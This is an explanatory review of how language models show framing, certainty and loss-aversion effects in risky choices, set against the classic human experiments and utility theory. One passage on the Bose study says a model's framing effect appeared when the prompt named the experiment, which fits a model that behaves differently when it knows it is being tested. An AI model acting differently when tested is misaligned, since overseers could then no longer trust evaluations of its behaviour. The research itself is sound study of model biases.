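# How step-by-step reasoning changes framing, certainty and loss-aversion effects in language models' risky choices

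## The choice problems, the biases and the ways a model can be made to reason

People's risky choices depend on how the options are worded and whether one of them is certain, and most people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Researchers have given the same choices to language models, some of which answer at once while others write out their reasoning first. The question is which of these effects the reasoning removes.

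### The original problems

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease with an expected toll of 600 deaths. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

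Here 72% took A. A second group, of 155, read the same story with the programmes reworded:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

Only 22% chose C, although C and D are programmes A and B reworded. University faculty and physicians reversed their choices in the same way. All four programmes leave 200 survivors on average, so the averages give no reason to prefer one over another. This reversal is the standard example of a framing effect, in which choices change when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses.

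Kahneman and Tversky's certainty problems, from their 1979 paper on prospect theory, change the probabilities rather than the wording. People first choose between an 80% chance of 4,000 and 3,000 for sure. They then choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, which is the same pair with both probabilities divided by four. People strongly prefer the sure 3,000 in the first choice but tend to take the chance of 4,000 in the second. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this result and adapts the pair for language models. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in 1981 with smaller prizes and real money for one participant in ten. Of 77 people, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Of 81 people offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the chance of $45.

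### Why no utility function fits the usual answers

Taking the sure 3,000 can be reasonable when that choice is considered on its own. The gamble has the higher expected value (the sum of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability), 3,200 against 3,000, but a person may feel that the fourth thousand adds less than each of the first three. Expected utility theory allows for this by giving each outcome x a utility u(x), any number that reflects how much the person values it. Under the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest sum of utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

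The trouble comes from the two answers together. Set u(0) = 0, which costs nothing because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Taking the sure 3,000 in the first choice means that

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

Taking the 4,000 in the second choice means that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Dividing both sides of the last inequality by 0.25 gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which is the opposite of the first inequality. No utilities can satisfy both, however cautious the person is.

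These answers break the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, if both lotteries otherwise give the same third outcome, C. In the certainty problems, C is nothing and the probability is 25%, so the sure 3,000 becomes a 25% chance of 3,000, and the 80% chance of 4,000 becomes a 20% chance of 4,000. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) discusses the same idea under the name "cancellation". The main argument for it is that only one state of the world will occur, so states in which both options give the same outcome should not affect the choice.

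The economist Maurice Allais had found the pattern in 1953 with larger sums. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives his version:

1. $1 million for certain.
2. An 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

And then:

3. An 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
4. A 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3. If we write the sums in millions and again set u(0) = 0, preferring option 1 means u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5). Preferring option 4 means 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), so the two preferences contradict each other, as before.

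The two constructions differ in how they get from the first choice to the second. Allais removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options. Kahneman and Tversky multiply both winning probabilities by a common factor, which is why Prelec calls the
result the common-ratio effect in *The Probability Weighting Function*. In both cases, an option that was certain becomes uncertain and loses more of its appeal than the change in probability accounts for. That excess is the certainty effect, the extra weight given to an outcome because it is certain. Detecting it takes both choices, because a person or model that takes the sure 3,000 in the first problem may just dislike risk. Only a switch to the riskier option in the second problem rules that out.

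### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation, prospect theory, changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses from a neutral reference point rather than their final wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight, which depends on the probability but is not equal to it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both changes. Over three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts, and the two psychologists fitted formulas to each student's choices. The value function is

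v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for losses.

The median for both α and β was 0.88. An exponent below 1 makes the curve flatten as the amounts grow, so the step from $10 to $20 counts for more than the step from $110 to $120. λ is the measure of loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size: λ = 1 means equal weight, and above 1 losses count more. Its median was 2.25. The weighting function for gains is

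w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of 0.61.

The function for losses has the same form, with a median exponent of 0.69. Both functions overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

These curves reproduce the usual choices in the certainty problems. If v(4,000) is set to 1, v(3,000) is about 0.78. The formula gives an 80% chance a weight of only 0.61, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1, so the sure 3,000 is worth more than the chance of 4,000 (0.78 against 0.61). In the second choice, the weights are 0.29 for a 25% chance and 0.26 for a 20% chance. The chance of 3,000 is therefore worth 0.29 × 0.78, or about 0.23, which is less than the 0.26 for the chance of 4,000. The preference switches because cutting the probability by a fifth lowers the weight by 39% when the starting point is certainty, but by only about 10% when it is 25%.

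Loss aversion affects choices about gambles that mix a possible gain with a possible loss. A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, for example, has an expected value of +$25. At 50%, the weights are 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. The value of the gain is 150^0.88, or 82.2, and the value of the loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5. The gamble's total value is 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −24, so a person with these parameters turns it down. If only λ changed, from 2.25 to 1, the total would be about +8.5 and the person would accept it.

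The estimate of λ depends on the curvature and weighting estimated along with it, so two experiments that fit different formulas can get different values of λ from identical choices. For the same reason, λ alone does not show how many dollars of gain would offset a dollar of loss. Tversky and Kahneman found that the smallest prize that would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable had a median of $202, or about two to one. The median parameters from the same experiment, put through the formulas above, imply a prize of about $274.

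### Three standards of rational choice

It is easy to call a choice rational without saying by which standard, and three standards are in play here.

The strictest standard is to maximise expected value. It leaves no room for any attitude to risk, so an 80% chance of 4,000 is valued at exactly 3,200. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses this benchmark, defining its ideal rational agent as a risk-neutral maximiser of expected payoff. Itzhak and colleagues describe the same standard when they write that rational agents choose the option with the highest expected value, but they attribute it to utility theory, which is more permissive.

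Risk aversion alone violates the expected-value standard but not the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money. The sure 3,000 is worth 54.8 to them and the 80% gamble 50.6, so they take the sure amount. When both probabilities are divided by four, the figures are 13.7 and 12.6, so they choose the 3,000 option again. They have passed up the higher expected value twice, but they would violate the independence axiom only if they switched options when the probabilities were divided.

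Not everyone accepts the axioms as definitive, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but includes risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences. Neth leaves open whether Allais's pattern is irrational and uses a rival theory that permits the pattern, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

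Hardly anyone disputes invariance, the requirement that a person give the same answer under two descriptions of one problem. Tversky and Kahneman ranked the principles behind expected utility by their appeal, with invariance at the top, as a condition that all accept, and independence at the bottom, as one that many theorists had rejected. A person who gives Allais's answers violates independence but still satisfies invariance if the answers stay the same however the options are worded.

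Another variant of the $30 and $45 problem separates the two failures. The game has a 75% chance of ending at once and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player gets either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The player must choose between these before the game begins. Overall, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Yet 74% of 85 people chose the $30 option, against 42% when Tversky and Kahneman stated the overall probabilities directly. They called this the pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 feels certain but isn't. The ordinary certainty effect conflicts with an axiom that a reasonable person might reject, but pseudocertainty is harder to excuse because the two problems differ only in description.

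Loss aversion is hard to place among these standards. Turning down the coin toss above forgoes expected value. An expected-utility maximiser could turn it down too, but Neth notes the known difficulty that a utility curve bent sharply enough to explain caution over small stakes predicts extreme caution over large ones. So a λ above 1 shows that a chooser departs from expected value, but whether it shows a more serious fault depends on the chooser's other choices.

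Someone who ranks options by expected value satisfies invariance automatically, but all the programmes in the Asian disease problem have the same expected value. A chooser that calculates those values finds a tie, still has to pick a programme, and may do so based on the wording. The percentage choosing each programme would then shift exactly as it does in a framing effect, even though the arithmetic was correct.

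### Framing is not reflection

A framing test keeps the outcomes fixed and changes how the text presents them. In one such test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine themselves $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. Another 128 people imagined themselves $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 64% took the gamble. With the starting sums included, both groups faced the same choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500.

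Without the starting sums, the problem becomes a reflection test, which compares choices between gambles that win money with choices between the same gambles when every win is turned into a loss. The final outcomes now differ. For the gains, a person with $1,000 chooses between ending up with $1,100 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or $1,200. For the losses, the choice is between $900 for sure and an even chance of $800 or $1,000.

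An expected-utility maximiser must pass the framing test, because $400 is worth the same under either description, but need not mirror their choices in the reflection test. With square-root utility over total wealth, the person with $1,000 can consistently maximise expected utility while being risk-averse in both cases. They take the sure option for gains (expected utility of 33.17 against 33.13) and for losses (30.00 against 29.95).

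Even prospect theory does not predict that choices about losses exactly mirror choices about gains. By the 1992 estimates, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, and a sure loss of $100 is as unpleasant as a 64% chance of losing $200. If the chance were 68% in both gambles, the typical participant would take the sure gain and also accept the sure loss.

The distinction between reflection and framing matters for scoring models. Ge and colleagues define frame consistency as 1 minus the average gap between p(gain) and 1 − p(loss), where p is the share of answers that pick a given option. A perfect score requires the choice to reverse when gains become losses. That suits a reflection test with a chooser who maximises expected value, since turning every win into a loss also reverses which option has the higher expected value. The square-root chooser, who takes the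 sure option both times, would score 0. The human answers to the Asian disease problem, 72% for the sure programme in one wording and 22% in the other, would score 0.94, even though they are the best-known inconsistency in the field. A framing test needs to compare p(gain) with p(loss) directly.

### What reasoning could repair

Tversky and Kahneman described two ways a chooser could give the same answer however a problem is framed. The chooser could translate each version into a common form before evaluating it, for instance by restating every programme as a number of survivors, or could rank the options by expected value.

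Their clearest example of people failing to restate a problem in an equivalent form involves two decisions taken together. Of 150 people, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the combined options written out, all of them chose the better one.

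If a model's written reasoning works in the same way, its choices should reflect the method it uses. Translating different descriptions of a problem into a common form can remove a framing effect, but it gives no reason to abandon the certainty effect or loss aversion, which can occur with a single description. Calculating expected values and choosing the highest would remove all three, along with ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't violate the axioms. If framing effects disappear but loss aversion remains, that would suggest translation, while the disappearance of all these effects together would suggest calculation.

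Evidence from humans gives some reason to doubt that reflection is enough to remove framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman showed both versions of the disease problem to the same respondents and discussed the inconsistency with them. Many still wanted to avoid risk when the problem described lives saved and take risks when it described lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. The two psychologists concluded that framing effects persist more like visual illusions than like errors of computation. In a related study that described cancer treatments using either survival or mortality rates, the wording swayed experienced physicians and business students with statistical training no less than it swayed clinic patients.

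### How reasoning enters an experiment

The baseline in most comparisons is a direct answer, in which the model names its choice without writing any reasoning first. This restricts only what the model writes, not how much it computes internally before the first word. A model trained to reason at length before answering may still do so in hidden text when the prompt asks for the choice alone, in which case its answer only appears direct.

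Prompted chain-of-thought is reasoning that an ordinary chat model writes before its choice because the prompt asks for it. The model's weights stay the same, so any difference from the direct answer comes from the request and the text that follows, but it is harder to separate their effects. "Think step by step" leaves the method open, while "calculate the expected value of each option" also specifies a standard of rationality. A change of choice after the second prompt may therefore show only that the model followed the instruction to apply that standard.

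Explaining a choice after making it is a different treatment from reasoning before it, though the two can look similar on the page. A language model generates its answer from left to right, so a sentence that follows the choice cannot have influenced it. The request for an explanation still can, because the model reads it before picking an option. Ge and colleagues compare three instructions, which ask for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence justification, or the choice with a brief mathematical one. Prompts that ask for a justification test the effect of reasoning only if the model writes the justification before the choice. Otherwise, they test only the effect of expecting to have to explain.

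Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that makes them produce reasoning tokens (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) before the visible answer. Running the same model on identical prompts with this mode on and off comes closest to isolating the effect of the reasoning itself, provided nothing else changes, such as the sampling settings or the space allowed for the reply. The comparison cannot show the effect of reasoning training, because that training has shaped the model's weights, which are the same in both modes. Even with the mode off, the model may answer much as it would after reasoning. If the results don't differ between modes, reasoning may have no effect, or training may have already built its benefit into the direct answers.

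The remaining comparison is between a reasoning-trained model and a related chat model tuned to follow instructions without that training. It measures the combined effect of the different weights and the extra text before the answer, but cannot separate the two. How else the models differ depends on the pair. Ge and colleagues study commercial models such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Chat, and open ones such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical variant, for which a common starting point is easier to establish. From the open pairs they conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. Separating the effect of training from that of written reasoning would require four conditions, with each model tested both answering directly and reasoning first.

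None of these designs rules out memorisation. The disease problem and the Allais problem appear in many textbooks, and a model that reasons step by step has more room to recognise the problem and repeat the accepted answer. Consistency on the original wording is therefore weaker evidence than consistency on a disguised version. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the material.

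## Gain and loss wording when models answer without reasoning

Chat models show a large framing effect when they choose without writing anything first. The size of the effect varies a lot with the problem's numbers and exact wording. Researchers first measured it in a model whose training data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment.

### GPT-3 and the disease problem

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave the Asian disease problem to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Their prompt ended with "Answer: Option", which left the model only a letter to fill in. In every prompt, the risky option's chance of saving everyone equalled the fraction of people the sure option saved. The prompts described the outcomes as either lives saved ("save") or deaths ("die"). They used eight population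 sizes, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven fractions, from 1/6 to 5/6. Jones and Steinhardt also varied which option came first and which was labelled A, in case GPT-3 favoured a position or a letter, giving 704 prompts in total.

When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, as in the original problem, GPT-3 took the risky option 11.3% of the time under the "save" wording and 60.0% under the "die" wording. In 1981, people took it 28% and 78% of the time.

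When the gamble's chance of saving everyone was above one half, the gap between the wordings almost closed. GPT-3 took the gamble 84.4% of the time under the save wording and 93.8% under the die wording. The two options still had the same expected value, because the fraction saved by the sure option rose with the probability. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might switch too, since a gamble with an 80% chance of saving everyone seems less risky. But if a model usually takes the gamble under one wording, the other wording can't raise that rate much further. A small framing gap may therefore reflect a strong preference for one option rather than a weaker effect of wording.

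*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) describes three later chatbots that each chose one programme when a disease problem was worded positively and the other when it was worded negatively. An updated version of one, Google's Bard, gave consistent answers in August 2023. The chatbots wrote long, incorrect explanations with their choices, so their answers were not direct in the sense used here.

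### Famous problems in the training data

A model could reproduce the human pattern just because its training data described it. Binz and Schulz (2022) raised this concern in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* after giving GPT-3 twelve short problems, most of them well known in psychology. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. None of the twelve problems compares gain and loss wording, but they show that familiar problems can be misleading tests.

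Small changes then produced answers that were neither correct nor typical of people. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to pick the cards that would test whether a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7, but picked A and K when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards as 4, 7, A and K.

Binz and Schulz report a framing effect in GPT-3, based on choices between well-known gambles from Kahneman and Tversky's work. But some of those gambles test reflection, where the outcomes themselves change from gains to losses, so they don't measure the effect of wording. For example, GPT-3 gave a 28% probability to choosing an 80% chance of winning $4,000 over a sure gain of $3,000, and a 69% probability to choosing an 80% chance of losing $4,000 over a sure loss of $3,000.

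To test the role of familiarity, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B a textbook framing problem about a disease and an invented logistics problem with the same structure. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented the choice as a routine task. The model nearly always took the sure option in the routine version, and the framing effect was about 2 percentage points on both problems. When the prompt named the psychological effect, the framing effect was 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on the invented one.

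If the model were repeating the published percentages, it should have shown the larger effect on the textbook problem. Bose suggests that it may have learned more generally that framing experiments are supposed to produce different answers for gains and losses. The results also fit a model that behaves differently when a prompt reveals that it is being tested. When the prompt named the experiment, adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the effect on the textbook problem to −32 points.

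These figures come from one model and one scenario of each kind. The model is reasoning-trained, so its steady choices in the unnamed condition are not evidence about answers given without reasoning. Still, the figures show that a model's knowledge of an experiment can create a framing effect. That knowledge might also hide one if the model has learned the accepted answer.

### Six chat models in 2026

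Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, measured the effect in newer models and with four scenarios instead of one. Each scenario puts 600 units at risk. The safe option keeps a third of them, and the gamble keeps either everything or nothing. In the original versions, the scenarios about a disease outbreak and a threatened $600,000 reserve fund use gain wording, while those about a forest fire and a storm threatening municipal equipment use loss wording.

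With only these versions, a difference between gains and losses could have come from the subject matter. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, which gives the same facts in the opposite wording. In the mirrored outbreak, for example, the safe option means that "400 people will die for certain". Their main comparison gives every subject equal weight under both wordings.

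Neither option is correct in general. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so the two options have the same expected value. In the other two scenarios, the probability is unknown, "plausibly between 10% and 50%", so the gamble could keep between 60 and 300 of the 600 units on average (in thousands of dollars for the fund).

The six models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, with thinking switched off in Gemini. The prompt asked for a single letter, A or B, and the order of the options varied at random. Each model answered every version 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The temperature was 1.0, which lets answers vary between runs. Including the conditions that supplied extra information, there were 11,519 choices.

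With no extra information, models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The table gives both rates, then the gap between them for each number of information cards the models could read before choosing.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
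| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The no-card effect does not depend on which scenario subjects had gain wording and which had loss wording. Every model showed a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios. The exact phrasing mattered more. Chandramouli and Gernand also tried two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Across the three versions, the no-card gap varied by 7 points in the steadiest model and 50 in the least steady. There is good evidence that all six models respond to gain and loss wording, but the size of any one model's gap depends partly on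 how the scenarios are phrased.

The researchers wanted to know whether more information would help models that are sensitive to whether a choice involves gains or losses. They tested no reasoning-trained models, which Ge and colleagues had found largely insensitive to this difference.

### Why the information cards are weak evidence of debiasing

Each scenario came with seven cards, and every card had one line about each option. Two cards covered the benefits and the worst case, and the others dealt with what the options cost, how soon they work, how reliable they are, what side effects they have and whom they affect. The model first saw the scenario and the names of the cards, and chose at most two, three or four of them. It then read those cards and answered with a letter.

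Of the 18 gaps measured with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without cards. Chandramouli and Gernand treated a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1's gap with four cards and Qwen3's gap with two met this criterion.

Even the large reductions may not mean that the models became less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards give reasons to avoid the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, the safe programme works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects at full scale. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the worst-case card lists the gamble's failure as "Likely (est. 50–90%)". When models could read three or four cards, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of its runs.

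A push towards the safe option almost automatically shrinks the gap between gain and loss wording. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so the push could raise that rate only a little, while it could raise the rate under loss wording a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example. Over all versions of the scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four. Yet the regression that Chandramouli and Gernand fitted to the same runs estimates that loss wording had about the same effect in both conditions, cutting the odds of a safe choice (safe choices divided by risky ones) to about an eighth. In Llama 4 Maverick, the estimated effect on the odds did weaken, so the limited room for increase under gain wording may not fully explain why the gaps shrank.

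The cards could also have produced real debiasing. The benefits card describes what each option saves, and the worst-case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both received the problem in both wordings. This is close to translating the problem into a common form, as Tversky and Kahneman described.

The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini make that explanation hard to accept as a general one. Their gaps were almost the same at the start, 62 and 60 points, but with four cards GPT-4.1's fell to 4 and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66. The two models read much the same material. GPT-4.1 opened the worst-case card in 99% of its four-card runs and the benefits card in 82%, against 95% and 86% for GPT-4o-mini. At least 81% of GPT-4o-mini's runs therefore included both wordings, along with several reasons to avoid the gamble. It still chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording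 and 34% under loss wording. The rise in its gap from 60 to 66 could be chance, but the rise from 36 with two cards to 66 with four is too large to be chance.

The reductions are even harder to interpret because adding cards also changed the prompt format. The model answered in one turn when it had no cards, but with cards it made a selection first and chose an option in a later turn. GPT-4.1's gap fell by about 51 points between no cards and two, where the format changed. A condition in which the model picked cards and received irrelevant text would have separated the effect of the format from that of the cards' content. Between two and four cards, where the format stayed the same, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

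In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained despite the cards came from the outbreak described by deaths. They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, and in about 97% or more of runs on every other scenario. That scenario is also the closest to the famous disease problem. The models may have responded to a familiar pattern or to the mention of deaths, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. They also point out that the two outbreak versions may not match exactly. "200 people are saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, while the mirrored version states that 400 die. Someone who assumes that a few of those 400 might survive would have a reason to prefer the safe option only under the first description.

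A comparison with 198 students at Penn State gives little evidence about how opening cards affects choices. When students opened no cards or one, they took the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. But the students saw only the four original scenarios, always with the two gain scenarios first, so wording, subject and order changed together. They also chose how many cards to open, and opened all four in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the later loss decisions. Students who read more may have been more careful or less tired to begin with.

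### When the choice stays the same and the probabilities move

Counting a model's choices can miss a lot, as a study of a different kind of model shows. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is built for fast decisions inside other software. It assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list and returns the most probable one, without writing any text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the original framing problem and an edited one, in both wordings and both option orders, 250 times each.

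On the original problem, loss wording barely changed Jev's choices, but it raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34.3 points. Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording. Jev also returns a confidence score, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus 1. The scores that Imperatrice and colleagues report imply that the certain option had a probability of about 95% under gain wording and about 60% under loss wording. Both are above 50%, so the choice almost always stayed the same.

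On the edited problem, loss wording had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of the risky option by an average of 10.7 points. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. The model may have memorised some answers, since it answered a well-known probability question correctly every time and an adapted version wrongly every time. But memorisation does not easily explain its consistent choices here, because they were even more consistent on the edited framing problem. One problem of each kind is too few to show which direction is typical.

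A shift in a model's probabilities can matter in practice even when its choice stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues describe software that acts automatically when the model assigns an option a probability of at least 80% and otherwise refers the case to a person. On the original framing problem, this software would act on the certain option under gain wording but refer the case to a person under loss wording, although Jev chooses the certain option under both.

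The way answers are selected also complicates comparisons between experiments. A chat model at a temperature of 1.0 draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, so over many runs a shift in probability appears as a shift in choices. If software drew Jev's answers this way, the 3-point effect would grow to about 34 points, larger than the no-card gap that Chandramouli and Gernand found in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always taking the most probable option can also exaggerate an effect, because a change from 51% to 49% reverses every choice. Two studies could therefore report different framing effects when their models differ mainly in how answers are selected.

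When a model writes its reasoning before answering, measuring the effect of the wording takes many runs, each with newly written reasoning. The probability of the final letter in a single run is not enough, because once the model has argued for one option, that option's letter is usually close to certain, however likely the model was to argue for it.

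## The certainty effect in instruction-tuned models

In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether language models prefer an option because it is certain. They changed the odds and kept the wording the same, the reverse of the framing experiments. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions.

### How the experiment works

In the control condition, both options are risky. In one item, which uses Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, option A is a 20% chance of $4,000 and option B is a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment condition, A becomes an 80% chance of $4,000 and B becomes $3,000 for certain. A has the higher expected value in both conditions ($800 against $750 in the control).

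Itzhak and colleagues generated 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts, with prizes between $2,400 and $5,000 and the options in both orders. Their bias score is

score = (share of treatment answers choosing B) − (share of control answers choosing B),

where B is always the lower-value option, the one that becomes certain. A model that chose B in 30% of control prompts and 80% of treatment prompts would score 0.50. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that certainty made the option less popular.

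Because of the subtraction, a model that is merely risk-averse and always chooses B scores zero, but so does a model that always picks the last option, whatever the prizes. The base version of GPT-3 did almost exactly that in a separate experiment on product choices, so a score of zero does not prove that a model has consistent preferences.

The written description of the treatment doesn't match the printed example. In the description, option B keeps its expected value but loses its risk, so a 25% chance of $3,000 would become a sure $750. In the example, B becomes a sure $3,000 and A's chance of winning also rises. The $750 version would not test the independence axiom, because someone could switch from A to B without violating any axiom. For example, a person whose utility is the amount raised to the power 0.9 is only slightly risk-averse. They would choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a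 25% chance of $3,000 (349 against 337 units of utility), but a sure $750 over the same 20% chance (387 against 349). In the printed example, they would choose the $4,000 gamble both times. Itzhak and colleagues report that their prizes and probabilities closely follow the original research, so the example is probably the better guide to the prompts the models received.

### What tuning changed

The experiment covers three model families. DaVinci is the base GPT-3 model. Itzhak and colleagues treat text-davinci-002 as its instruction-tuned version and text-davinci-003 as a version further trained on human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The other two families, T5 and Mistral 7B, each have an open base model and one instruction-tuned version.

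| Base model | Score | Tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | 0.00 | text-davinci-002 | 0.24 |
| DaVinci | 0.00 | text-davinci-003 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | Flan-T5 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 |

All four tuned models scored significantly above zero, but the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The increase was largest in the GPT-3 family, but its cause is the hardest to identify because OpenAI did not publish exactly how those models differ. Mistral gives a cleaner comparison because, according to Itzhak and colleagues, its two versions differ only in instruction tuning.

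Mistral may have had the certainty effect before instruction tuning. The researchers also put a few unrelated examples before the question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models the format. With these examples, the base version's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without them. The examples contained nothing about risk, so the base model may already have had the tendency and shown it only once the format was clear. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples, so this explanation doesn't extend to them.

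GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose when the prompt included no example. With one example, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003 in the same format. OpenAI had not released a base version of GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could measure how tuning had changed it.

All of these scores come from direct answers, because no condition let a model reason before choosing between the lotteries. The standard prompt ended with "Answer:", and the tuned Mistral model was told to give only its choice.

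### What a positive score can prove

A chooser with fixed utilities who never makes mistakes would score zero on items like the printed one, but one who does make mistakes could have a positive score.

With square-root utility again, the sure $3,000 beats the 80% gamble by 4.2 units, but the lead shrinks to 1.0 when both chances are a quarter as large. A chooser who is more likely to pick the better option when its lead is larger, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lead/2)), would take the $3,000 option 89% of the time in the treatment and 63% of the time in the control. The resulting score of 0.26 is close to those of text-davinci-002 and the tuned Mistral, even though this chooser gives certainty no extra weight. The tuned models gave their most probable answer each time, but small differences between prompts could have had the same effect as random mistakes.

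If the $3,000 option has the higher utility, mistakes of this kind can't produce a score above 0.50, because the chooser still takes that option at least half the time in both conditions. But text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Since shares must lie between 0% and 100%, the model must have chosen the lower-value option in at most 33% of control prompts and at least 67% of treatment prompts, which means its majority choice reversed, as it does in people.

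text-davinci-003's score is therefore good evidence of a real certainty effect, provided the two sets of prompts offered comparable lotteries. The sets can't have matched one for one, because one had 504 prompts and the other had 336. The smaller scores are ambiguous without the two shares used to calculate each difference.

### Does tuning cause the effect?

Later work by some of the same researchers weakens the original claim about tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report that instruction tuning moved OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, in the opposite direction, from 0.00 to −0.13.

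They also repeated the tuning of OLMo and T5 three times each, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. OLMo scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 in the three runs, and T5 scored 0.25, −0.01 and 0.11. Chance in training can therefore move the score by about 0.3, slightly more than the difference between Mistral and its tuned version. These runs adjusted fewer weights than full tuning does, so full tuning might give steadier scores. The 0.67 for text-davinci-003 is still far above all six of these scores.

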